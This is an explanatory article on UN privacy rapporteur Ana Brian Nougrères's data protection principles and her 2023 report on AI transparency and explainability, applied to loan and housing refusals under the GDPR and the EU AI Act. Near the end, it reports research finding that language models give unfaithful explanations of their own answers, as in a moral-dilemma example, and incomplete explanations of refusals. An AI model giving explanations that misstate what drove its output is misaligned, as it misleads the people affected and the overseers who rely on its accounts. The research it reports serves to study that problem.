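# Ana Brian Nougrères on privacy, transparency and explainability of AI

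## Who Ana Brian Nougrères is and the data protection principles she starts from

Ana Brian Nougrères is a Uruguayan lawyer who specialises in data protection, the law governing what organisations may do with information about people. Since August 2021 she has been the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, an independent expert who studies how states and companies treat people's private information and reports on it to the UN. In 2023 she applied data protection to artificial intelligence in a report on transparency (telling people who processes their data, why, and with what consequences) and explainability (being able to give a person the reasons for a particular decision). The report builds on her work from 2022, when she compared seven international sets of privacy rules and drew ten principles from them.

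### Career and mandate

Brian Nougrères practised law in Montevideo from 1986 to 2024 and also worked as a data protection consultant, according to *Ana Brian Nougrères*, a biography for a 2024 conference. Since 2000 she has taught data protection and technology law at the law school of the Universidad de la República, Uruguay's main public university. She has also taught engineers at the Universidad de Montevideo since 2014 and students of data science for business there since 2022. Her legal training shows in her reports, where she mostly compares legal texts to find common ground and includes little technical analysis and few case studies.

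The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, appointed Ana Brian Nougrères in July 2021, and she started on 1 August. Anyone can apply for such a post. According to the International Service for Human Rights' *How special procedures are nominated and appointed*, five ambassadors, one from each UN region, rank the candidates, interview about five, and pass three names to the Council's president, who usually picks the first.

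As a Special Rapporteur, Ana Brian Nougrères can gather information, visit countries, point out bad practice and recommend changes. Her recommendations are not binding, and she cannot fine a company, strike down a law or decide an individual's case. She is not UN staff and receives no salary. UN Mongolia's *Prioritize increasing citizen awareness of right to privacy, says expert* (2025) describes her visit to Mongolia in April 2025, which illustrates the job. She spent seven days meeting officials, academics, business leaders and civil society groups, welcomed the country's new data protection law, urged the government to change how it enforces that law, and promised the Council a report.

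AI was within her remit from the start. In its 2021 resolution extending the privacy mandate, the Human Rights Council named artificial intelligence, automated decision-making and profiling among the technologies that increasingly affect privacy.

She reports to the Human Rights Council and to the General Assembly in New York, where every UN member state has a seat. The General Assembly received both her 2022 report on principles and her 2023 report on AI. She may report there less often in future. In March 2026, a group of human rights organisations objected to talks in the Council about having its experts report to the General Assembly less frequently (humanrightsdefenders.blog, 2026).

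The Human Rights Council's *Terms of office of special procedure mandate-holders* (2008) limits anyone in a position like hers to six years, which for thematic posts means two three-year terms. Counted from 1 August 2021, her six years run out at the end of July 2027. The Council extended the post itself for three years in April 2024, without a vote, and can extend it again for a successor.

### The first report: Latin America as a model

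Brian Nougrères opened her term with a twelve-page report, *Privacy and personal data protection in Ibero-America: a step towards globalization?* (2022). Ibero-America here means Latin America, Spain and Portugal.

Brian Nougrères starts from the problem that personal data cross borders over the internet while most national laws do not, so protecting the data depends on agreement between states. In March 2022 she told the Human Rights Council that the first step was cooperation and harmonisation, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses the Right to Privacy* (2022). She cited Ibero-America as evidence that a large and varied group of countries can harmonise their approach. In her account, reported in Digital Watch's *49th Human Rights Council session* (2022), three political declarations in 2003 and 2004 committed governments to data protection, and several Latin American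 states then passed laws modelled on European ones. Most of the region's constitutions already recognised privacy as a fundamental right. She suggested that if these countries could converge while keeping their own legal systems, others might do the same.

Much of this convergence happened through the Ibero-American Data Protection Network (Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos), an association of the region's data protection authorities. It grew out of a June 2003 meeting in La Antigua, Guatemala, attended by representatives of 14 countries. The Network's *Estándares de Protección de Datos Personales para los Estados Iberoamericanos* (2017) sets out common, non-binding standards that states can use as a template for a first data protection law or to update an old one. Brian Nougrères worked from this version. The revised *Estándares de Protección de Datos de los Estados Iberoamericanos*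 (2026), approved in Cartagena, Colombia, on 26 May 2026, added references to AI in the preamble, including human supervision, technical documentation and periodic audits of automated systems.

The regional success may not be repeated worldwide. The Network's preamble describes European Union law as an obligatory reference for national laws in the region, which suggests that Latin American states agreed largely because each borrowed from that law. They also share two closely related languages and a broadly similar legal tradition. Countries with neither may be slower to adopt the European pattern, and at the March debate one speaker said there were many approaches to protecting privacy. Agreement is incomplete even within the region. The Network concedes that some member countries still have no data protection law and that the others define the basic concepts differently.

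The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), an organisation of judges and lawyers, welcomed the report but asked Brian Nougrères to add to her map of legislation an assessment of what happens in practice, including what companies do and how the use of AI is growing. It also asked whether people in the region can get a remedy when someone violates their privacy, and what she could do to make national supervisors more independent.

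The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, was blunter. In *Interactive dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on privacy* (2022), APC and two Latin American organisations, Derechos Digitales and Intervozes, agreed that harmonisation matters but held that existing laws and institutions do not effectively protect Latin Americans. They said that governments in the region routinely run surveillance without asking whether it is necessary or proportionate, that public bodies rarely consider data protection when they buy facial recognition systems, and that enforcement lags far behind the technology. In a paper that June, Derechos Digitales (2022) listed Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay among the countries in the region that do have laws, so a good part of the complaint concerns states that would look fine in a comparison of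 statutes.

Brian Nougrères did not really dispute any of this. In the same session she said that legal provisions were not enough, because rights must also exist in reality, and she closed by naming three things that make privacy rights work: administrative action, an authority that answers for breaches, and access to the courts. When she presented her 2024 report to the Council, on safeguards and remedies, she argued that people must be able to reach whoever handles their data and get an adequate answer in good time, as the Geneva Centre (2024), a human rights think tank, noted. The critics' objection therefore applies to her method more than to her opinions. Her next report again compared texts, which can show that states have promised similar things but not whether they keep those promises.

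### Ten principles from seven sets of rules

*Personal data* is information about an identified or identifiable person, whom lawyers call the *data subject*. *Processing* is anything an organisation does with that data, including collecting, storing, analysing and deleting it. The *controller* is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, and a *processor*, such as a cloud storage company, processes it on the controller's behalf. *Profiling* is the automated use of data to evaluate something about a person, such as their creditworthiness or conduct. An *automated decision* is one that software makes with little or no human judgement.

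In July 2022 Brian Nougrères, in *Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data*, compared how seven international documents formulate the basic duties of controllers:

- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law;
- Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as modernised in 2018, which states outside Europe can also join;
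- the UN's guidelines on computerised personal data files, a General Assembly resolution from 1990;
- the Ibero-American Network's standards of 2017;
- the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries;
- the privacy framework of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies;
- the updated privacy principles of the Organization of American States (OAS), from 2021.

She went through them clause by clause and sorted what she found under ten headings.

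| Principle | What it asks of the controller | Agreement among the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, lawfulness and legitimacy | Process data only on a ground that the law recognises, and respect human rights throughout | Consent is a ground in six, legal authority in five, a contract in four, the controller's "legitimate interest" in three |
| Consent | Where consent is the ground, get it before starting; it must be free, specific, informed, unequivocal and revocable | A general ground in six; the UN guidelines mention it only for new, incompatible purposes |
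| Transparency | Tell people in plain language who is processing their data, for what purpose and what rights they have | Six; absent from the UN guidelines |
| Purpose | Set an explicit, specific, legitimate and relevant purpose, and stay within it | All seven |
| Fairness | Keep to the terms on which people gave their data, and do not deceive them | All seven, though some apply it only to collection |
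| Proportionality | Among the methods that would achieve the purpose, choose the least invasive | All seven, usually under another name |
| Minimization | Use no more data than the purpose requires | A principle of its own only in the GDPR; the others fold it into a neighbouring one |
| Quality | Keep data accurate, complete and up to date | All seven on accuracy, five on completeness |
| Responsibility | Put measures in place to comply, and be able to prove it | Six; only the GDPR and the Ibero-American standards list concrete measures |
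| Security | Guard data against loss, leaks and tampering, in proportion to the risk | All seven; five also require notice of breaches to the supervisory authority |

Some of these principles overlap. Proportionality and minimization are hard to distinguish, and Brian Nougrères treats them as closely linked. Roughly, minimization limits the amount of data, while proportionality also covers what the controller does with them. For example, a bank might hold only the data it needs but still analyse them in a needlessly intrusive way.

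She writes that the principles as a set are not "mere recommendations" but a structural part of the legal system, because they guide the interpretation of particular rules and fill the gaps between them. This works well where a data protection law exists. A judge who meets a technology that the legislature never considered can still ask what the purpose of the processing was and whether the controller kept to it. In a country without such a law there is much less to interpret, and most of her seven documents do not bind states. Five are guidelines or recommendations, and only the GDPR and Convention 108+ are binding law. The agreement she documents is therefore broad, but much of it is on texts that governments can accept without taking on legal obligations.

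Agreement among the documents also declines as the rules become more detailed. On transparency, six of the documents require controllers to disclose their identity and purpose. Five require them to disclose the recipients of the data and the rights of the data subject, and only three require them to disclose the legal basis. She concludes that the common elements "could serve as a basis" for a global consensus.

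Purpose is the most central of the ten principles, since proportionality, minimization and quality all depend on knowing what the data are for. Once the controller has achieved the purpose, continued processing is no longer legitimate unless a rule expressly allows it. Brian Nougrères applied this principle in her 2023 report to the Council, which covered purpose limitation, deletion and accountability for the personal data that public bodies had collected because of COVID-19.

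### Where model training strains the principles

The following example is this report's own, because Brian Nougrères does not test the ten principles on the training of an AI model. Suppose a telephone company has ten years of customer records, with names, addresses, bills, call times and complaints. It collected them to provide a service and charge for it. Now it wants to use them to train a model that predicts which customers are about to leave, so that it can offer them discounts.

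Several principles apply without much trouble. For security, the company restricts and logs access to the training data and encrypts them, much as it would for any other database. For responsibility, it keeps a record of what it did and, where the risk to customers is high, assesses that risk before it starts, as the GDPR requires. Data quality also benefits the company, because outdated records lead to poor predictions. The company can provide basic transparency by writing to its customers about the plan.

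The purpose principle is harder to satisfy, because the customers handed over their data to get a phone line, not to have their behaviour predicted. The company might argue that the new use is compatible with the original purpose, since the APEC framework, for example, permits compatible uses. It might also argue that the prediction counts as statistics, since four of the seven documents allow later use for statistical, historical or scientific purposes. The second argument looks weak, because the company wants to act on individual customers, and the GDPR's preamble says that statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. The records of former customers are even harder to justify, because the company no longer needs them for billing. But those records are the most important for the model, because they show what customers do before they leave.

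Minimization is difficult because nobody knows in advance which data the model needs. Late-night calls may predict departures or may be useless, and the usual way to find out is to include them. A controller who must limit data to what is necessary has to judge necessity before running that test. The company can partly address this by starting with a few fields, adding others only if accuracy clearly improves, and stripping out names. But developers have an incentive to collect more, and developers of large language models have generally done so. *Large language models and data protection* (2024), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes models whose developers scraped training data indiscriminately and tended to collect as much as they could.

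Consent has to be specific and revocable, and both requirements can be hard to meet with AI. Specific consent is manageable for one model with one task, but much less so if the company later wants to reuse the model for credit checks or sell it. If a customer withdraws consent, the company can delete her row from the database, but training has already adjusted the model's parameters partly on the basis of that row. The dependable way to undo this is to train the model again without her data, which few companies will do for one person. Privacy International reports that AI companies struggle to honour existing data rights because of how language models work, and that such models sometimes reproduce personal data from their training material. A company can avoid the consent problem by relying on another ground, most likely its legitimate interest, but only three of the seven documents recognise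 that one.

Brian Nougrères herself wrote little about AI in July 2022. She names it in her introduction as one of the technologies whose misuse the principles should prevent, and in her conclusion as one of the problems that a global consensus could help with. Her one substantive passage, paragraph 55, concerns a different principle, transparency. She found that, of the seven documents, only the GDPR obliges controllers to tell people that automated decision-making, including profiling, is taking place, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. She singles out this duty as particularly noteworthy because it helps people understand how an organisation will process their data, for example whether AI is involved. Her count covers what controllers must disclose without being asked, but not what a person can find out by making a request.

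She had made the same argument to the Council in March, when she said that the effect of algorithms on human rights needed more study and that greater transparency, from the collection of data to the end of their life, could solve the problem. Transparency would solve part of the problem for the telephone company's customers. Customers who learn about the model can object, complain to the supervisory authority or change provider. If they do none of these, the company still uses as many fields of their billing data as before for a purpose other than billing.

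## The 2023 report on transparency and explainability in AI

In *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, Brian Nougrères (2023) argues that people affected by an AI decision need to know which data and reasoning produced it, because otherwise they cannot find a mistake in it and defend themselves. The twenty-page report, dated 30 August 2023, expands the one paragraph on automated decisions in her 2022 report and adds explainability, which was not among the ten principles in the earlier report.

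### How she put the report together

Most of the report consists of quotations. Brian Nougrères draws on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, the 2019 ethics guidelines of a Commission expert group, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, several opinions by European data protection authorities, and two 2019 guides by the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. She joins the passages with short comments and adds examples of national laws, mostly Latin American. She did not conduct her own study, and she does not describe any particular AI system or anyone harmed by one.

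Most of these sources date from 2019 to 2021. She does not discuss generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public for nine months. Her recommendations are general enough to cover it, but many of the passages she quotes on disclosure assume a system that uses someone's data to produce a score or a decision.

Brian Nougrères rarely comments on the passages she quotes, so readers can easily mistake a quoted position for hers. Her own views appear mainly in paragraph 50, on due process, and in the conclusions and recommendations. Elsewhere, the positions she quotes sometimes conflict. Under the Commission's white paper, an AI application is high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use carry significant risks, so a hospital's appointment system would probably not qualify. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted certain safeguards for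 every AI application, including full transparency about its goals, use and design. Brian Nougrères does not say which approach she prefers, but her conclusions set no risk threshold.

The report mistakenly lists the Council of Europe among the bodies behind the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles. The correct body is the Council of the EU, a different organisation. Its president signed the declaration with the presidents of the Parliament and the Commission on 15 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *European declaration on digital rights and principles*.

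### Risks in data, algorithms and outputs

Brian Nougrères bases her account of what can go wrong on a 2019 study by Alejandro Useche and Jeimy Cano of robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice. Useche and Cano place the risks at three points. The input data may be partial, manipulated, outdated, inconsistent or irrelevant. The algorithm may contain biased programming logic or unforeseen functions, or may run in conditions its designers did not plan for. The output may be imprecise or may not fit the input data.

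Suppose a housing office uses software to screen applications. The data are wrong if an applicant's savings figure is two years old. The algorithm is wrong if it counts a parent's savings as the applicant's. The output is wrong if the program turns a borderline case into a flat refusal. The applicant can't tell these errors apart, because the office sends the same refusal letter each time.

### Transparency before and during processing

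Brian Nougrères treats transparency mainly as notice that a controller gives without waiting for a complaint. She starts from the disclosures she listed in 2022, such as the controller's identity and purpose. She also wants controllers to adapt the wording for children when the data are about children.

AI adds to this list. In its white paper, the Commission asks for clear information about what a system can do, the conditions under which it works as intended and how accurate it is likely to be. It also wants people to know when they are dealing with a machine. The EU's data protection authorities go further and want people told whenever their data are used to train a model or make a prediction. The telephone company in the earlier example would therefore have to write to its customers before training started, including any it never used the model on.

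The most concrete guidance comes from the Spanish Data Protection Agency. It warns that technical references to the algorithm may confuse people or tire them out, and suggests telling them instead about:

- the data behind the decision in detail, including how old they are;
- the relative weight of each item of data;
- the quality of the training data and the type of model;
- any profiling and its implications;
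- the system's error rate or precision;
- whether a qualified human supervises it;
- audits and certifications;
- any information about identifiable third parties in the system, and the ban on using it without a legal basis.

The Ibero-American Network similarly holds that controllers need not fully explain the algorithm or disclose it. They should describe the basics of how the model works and how it weights and correlates the data. The Network suggests using videos, cartoons and standard icons for this. It also wants controllers to tell people how to ask for human intervention, and to check that whoever first collected the data told people about the planned use of AI.

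This is sensible, since few applicants could use source code. But eight kinds of information, some of them statistical, are a lot to fit into a short notice. Weights are also much easier to report for some systems than for others. With a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, the office can state exactly how much savings count. In a large neural network, the effect of savings may depend on everything else in the application, so there may be no single weight to report.

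The main reason for this disclosure, according to the Commission, which she quotes, is that opacity makes it hard to "identify and prove possible breaches of laws", including those that protect fundamental rights. General notice helps a regulator or a journalist do this, but it helps a refused applicant less because it describes how the system treats everyone, not what happened in that applicant's case.

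### Explainability after a decision

The report's central argument is in paragraph 50, where Brian Nougrères reasons roughly that due process requires explainability, because people cannot defend themselves against a decision without knowing the data about them that it rests on and the logic that leads from the data to the result. Either may be wrong, and only someone who knows both can tell whether the decision is correct and, if it is not, produce evidence against it.

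The housing example shows why she asks for both. An applicant who sees the savings figure can tell if it is out of date. If the figure is right but includes a parent's money, the applicant also needs to know the rule.

The argument establishes that an explanation is necessary for a defence, but not that it is enough. Somebody with the power to change the decision also has to listen, and the report contains little about that beyond a quotation from a 2020 resolution in which the world's privacy regulators asked for an accountable human to whom people can take their concerns. Some errors also can't be seen in a single case. If software refuses women more often than comparable men, the explanation given to one woman may look reasonable, and only a comparison of many decisions would reveal the problem. An outside audit is more useful for finding such errors than an individual right to an explanation.

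She quotes the legal scholar Nelson Remolina Angarita, who holds that an explanation should at least be clear, simple, complete, truthful and easily understood. Remolina adds that listing the input data without explaining the logic is not enough, and that the task is achievable if controllers are willing to explain. Ignacio Gavilán, whom she also quotes, is more cautious and writes of "profound technical difficulties".

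She then summarises four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Her summary differs in places from the original paper, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021).

| Principle | NIST's original | Brian Nougrères's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | The same |
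| Meaningful | The intended audience can understand the explanation | The same |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works | The technical explanation is rigorous, accurate and comprehensive |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for and when confident enough in its output | The controller makes clear that the system has limits and is not infallible |

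The third row matters most for her argument. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If a housing office wrongly refuses an applicant but reports its reasoning accurately, the applicant can contest the decision. An applicant who is correctly refused but given a false reason will waste time disputing something that played no part. Her summary omits this distinction, and she calls for comprehensive explanations where the original accepts short ones for some audiences. The original is also stricter on the fourth principle. It requires a system built to identify birds to decline to name a species when shown an apple, whereas a standard disclaimer at the bottom of a letter would nearly satisfy her version.

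### Conclusions and recommendations

Brian Nougrères draws four conclusions:

1. Transparency and explainability help to build trust in AI and to respect human rights.
2. Developers must be open about how they collect, store and use data, how AI reaches decisions, how reliable those decisions are and how secure the information is.
3. People affected by a decision deserve a clear, simple, complete, truthful and understandable explanation, which also protects their right to a defence and due process.
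4. Both principles demand clarity, completeness, truthfulness, impartiality and publicity, for the decisions as well as for the logic behind them.

The third repeats Remolina's formula almost word for word, so Brian Nougrères adopts a position that she quotes in paragraph 58. In the fourth, she presumably uses "publicity" to mean openness about how organisations decide, since a privacy expert would be unlikely to ask them to publish decisions about named people.

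She then urges states to:

1. promote transparency in AI, to reduce the risks of opacity;
2. write the principle of explainability into their laws, so that people can understand decisions and defend their rights;
3. promote ethical practices that ensure both principles in AI projects;
4. support education and digital literacy, so that people can demand respect for their rights.

Only the second asks for legislation, and it leaves states to work out which decisions need an explanation, how quickly it must arrive, and what happens to a controller who refuses. Brian Nougrères also does not address trade secrets, although Phillips and colleagues list the exposure of proprietary details among the risks of explaining a system. A company could raise that objection to almost any law requiring explanations, so a legislature would need an answer to it.

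### The debate of 13 October 2023

She presented the report in New York to the Third Committee, which handles human rights for the General Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2023), the EU's representative asked which regulatory tool would best keep AI compatible with human rights, and what the UN could do to promote transparency and explainability. Austria asked whether users had any protection from automated processing, how they could opt out, and what good practice in digital literacy she had seen. Malaysia asked about the biggest challenge in building transparency into AI governance, and warned that privacy protection must not hold back innovation, especially in developing countries.

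Answering the delegations together, she said the first step was national regulation for specific domains. Where no specific rules existed, protection should rest on general principles such as purpose and proportionality. She added that international problems needed global solutions. On literacy, she distinguished schooling, which can introduce privacy at different ages, from campaigns for the general public. She agreed with Malaysia that reducing risks should not curtail innovation.

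The record contains no direct answer to Malaysia's question about the biggest challenge or Austria's question about opting out. Her report could have helped answer Austria's question, because it included the view of the Commission's expert group that people should have the option of dealing with a human where fundamental rights require it.

Syria's delegate asked whether the supervisory authority that receives complaints would be a law enforcement body, how ready people in developing countries were to let AI decide for them, and whether explainability or accuracy mattered more. The first and third questions were based on positions that Brian Nougrères had only reported. The right to complain came from her summary of EU law, and the idea of a trade-off came from the expert group, which wrote that making a system more explainable "may reduce its accuracy" and that making it more accurate may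 reduce its explainability. She replied that the principles did not conflict with accuracy and that both could be achieved together. The United Nations' press account of the meeting, *Third Committee Underscores Need for Legally Binding Tool*, records that she also offered to discuss Syria's questions with the delegate separately.

### Does explainability cost accuracy?

The argument for a trade-off is that a model simple enough for a person to follow may miss complicated patterns in the data. Phillips and colleagues note that researchers disagree about this, and that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks interpretable models can often perform as well as more complex ones.

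Recent tests on tables of data, which most lending and benefits decisions use, mostly support Brian Nougrères's position. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues built a model that adds up the contributions of individual features and combinations of features, so that a person can inspect each one. It ranked in the top third on a large benchmark, against 29 competing methods for predicting numbers and 32 for sorting cases into categories.

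*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Large pretrained neural networks, which are much harder to inspect, had the best average results. The paper's review of earlier work nevertheless finds that interpretable models often give up little accuracy. The expert group's cautious wording, that trade-offs "might have to be made", therefore fits the evidence slightly better than her flat denial. But the loss of accuracy is usually small, and it seems worth accepting when a decision seriously affects someone's life.

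A lender can also keep the opaque model and add a separate tool that explains the model's results afterwards. Baesens and colleagues describe this as common practice in credit scoring. Adding the tool does not make the decisions less accurate, but its explanation only approximates the model and may be wrong.

### Do explanations reflect how the output was produced?

Large language models raise this problem in an acute form, because they will explain any answer fluently when asked. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually drove the answer. A model received a short profile, of a heart patient for instance, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A second model then had to predict how the first would answer for a similar profile that differed in one or two features.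 It predicted once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the prediction. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise correct predictions from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

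Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from an unrelated model that gave the same answer helped a little less, which suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

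Someone who received that explanation would prepare a defence against the wrong principle. The exact rates may not apply to people refused a service today, because the study used other models as readers and developers have since released newer systems. But among the commercial models, Mayne and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger ones to give more faithful explanations.

Models have also done badly at identifying what would have changed their answer, which is often what a refused applicant most wants to know. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, all now superseded, to propose such changes. The proposed changes usually flipped the answer but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the proposals were usually too small. In an income prediction task, the share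 of proposals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

An explanation can be true and still not help the person who receives it. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied refusals decided by fixed rules and explained by a language model. One family was ineligible for US public housing on two grounds, because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would get a second refusal. An applicant can succeed by acting on an explanation only if it cites, for every independent ground for refusal, something the applicant can change.

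In tests of 20 models on refusals that mostly had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason did not give the applicant enough information to overturn the refusal. The strongest commercial models gave enough information in 92% to 99% of cases overall, but their average fell to 84% where there were four or more grounds. The rules were exact and entirely readable, so a trade-off between accuracy and explainability cannot account for the failures.

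They lacked completeness, one of the qualities in the formula that Brian Nougrères adopted from Remolina. When Arunkumar asked the models to name every rule behind a refusal, all the weaker ones improved, but the smaller models' explanations grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6. Simplicity and completeness therefore conflict to some extent, though the longer letter is clearly better for a family about to reapply for housing.

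## What a person refused a loan by an algorithm can demand under each law

Suppose Elena asks her bank for a loan to repair her roof. The bank's software, a model trained on past loans, estimates an 11% chance that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%. Her estimate is high mainly because the bank's records show her paying 600 a month on existing debts, but 250 of that is for a car loan she paid off in the spring. With the correct figure of 350, the model would have estimated 6% and she would have got the loan. In its letter, the bank tells her only that she does not meet its lending criteria.

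Elena deserves a clear, simple, complete, truthful and understandable explanation of the reasons for the refusal, by the standard Brian Nougrères set in 2023. A letter that gave the 600, the two percentages and how much her debts counted in the result would probably be enough, and Elena would spot the mistake at once. But what she can demand from the bank depends on where she applied.

### The GDPR

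If Elena's bank is in Spain, the GDPR applies. Under Article 13, the bank must tell her about its automated decisions and the logic behind them when it collects her data from her, a duty that Brian Nougrères singled out in 2022. Article 14 requires the same for data that the bank gets from someone else, such as a credit agency. These notices describe the system in general and normally arrive before any decision, so they can't explain why the bank refused her loan. Article 15 lets her ask for the information herself, including after the refusal. The bank then has one month to answer, which it can extend by two more if the request is complicated.

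Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

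Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. The preamble does, but a preamble creates no rights by itself, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *Legal safeguards for personal data protection and privacy in the digital age* (Brian Nougrères, 2024) compares the laws of Australia, Ecuador, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, including the GDPR. It lists Ecuador and South Africa, but not Spain, as countries where people can ask for a reasoned explanation of an automated decision, so Brian Nougrères seems to have read the GDPR cautiously.

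### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the argument on 27 February 2025, in a case much like Elena's. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019.

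CK still got no proper explanation. The company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, but the operator had turned her down for bad credit. When she tried to enforce the 2019 decision, the City of Vienna held that the company had already done enough, so she sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

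The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It reasoned that CK could not use her right to contest the decision without understanding the reasons for it, which is essentially Brian Nougrères's argument from due process. The company had to give this explanation even if its system was complex, but it did not have to disclose everything on the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would count as an explanation, because ordinary people could not follow them.

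The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would work well for Elena, whose existing repayments are 350 a month. If the bank wrote that it would have approved her with repayments of 500 or less, she would know that something was wrong. The bank should calculate the 500 from the scoring model itself, because language models did badly when Mayne and colleagues asked them for the smallest change that would alter a result. The bank should also give any other ground for refusal, which the model in Arunkumar's housing example failed to do.

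The ruling separates the logic from the data, which a person can access and check for errors under a different part of Article 15. Elena should therefore ask for both the logic and a copy of her data, then use Article 16 to have the car loan corrected.

Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another customer's data, must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Elena's bank can still keep some of its model secret, but it cannot decide alone what counts as a secret. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling answers an objection that Brian Nougrères left open in 2023.

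### When a human signs the refusal

The right the CJEU recognised covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The CJEU partly closed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If an outside agency had scored Elena, she could demand the explanation from that agency, even though a bank employee formally made the decision.

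Elena's case is less clear because the bank runs its own model. If an employee merely confirms what the software recommends, the decision probably still counts as solely automated. If the employee reads the file and sometimes overrules the software, it probably does not, and Elena would then lose the right to an explanation under the GDPR, even if the wrong debt figure had persuaded the employee too. Brian Nougrères's conclusion is broader and covers every decision made "on the basis of artificial intelligence", whoever signs it. She noted in 2023 that the GDPR was only partially aligned with the safeguards that the world's privacy regulators had called for, which included explanations on request.

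### Pending changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*, the amendments would loosen some transparency requirements and significantly change the EU's approach to automated decisions. One amendment would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision.

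The member states were less keen on changing the structure of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped those changes. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which the two will negotiate. The Parliament or the Commission could still revive the Article 22 changes then.

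The dispute in October was mostly about training. The Council's text, as Rudl describes it, would let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, though people would keep a right to object. The campaign group noyb reads it as letting AI companies use almost any personal data they can obtain (noyb's *AI* (2026)). If the text becomes law, Elena's bank could more easily train its model on old customer records. This change concerns the bank's grounds for using personal data, which are separate from Elena's right to hear why it refused her a loan.

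### The EU AI Act

The AI Act better covers refusals that a human signs, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so Elena could ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it therefore matters most for decisions in which an employee played a real part.

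Two other articles help Elena less than their subject suggests. Article 13, on transparency, covers what the developer of a high-risk system must tell the organisation that uses it, including how accurate the system is and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. This helps Elena indirectly, because a bank that bought its software can hardly explain a model it does not understand. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, so Elena would have to be told if a chatbot took her application, but she would not learn why she was refused.

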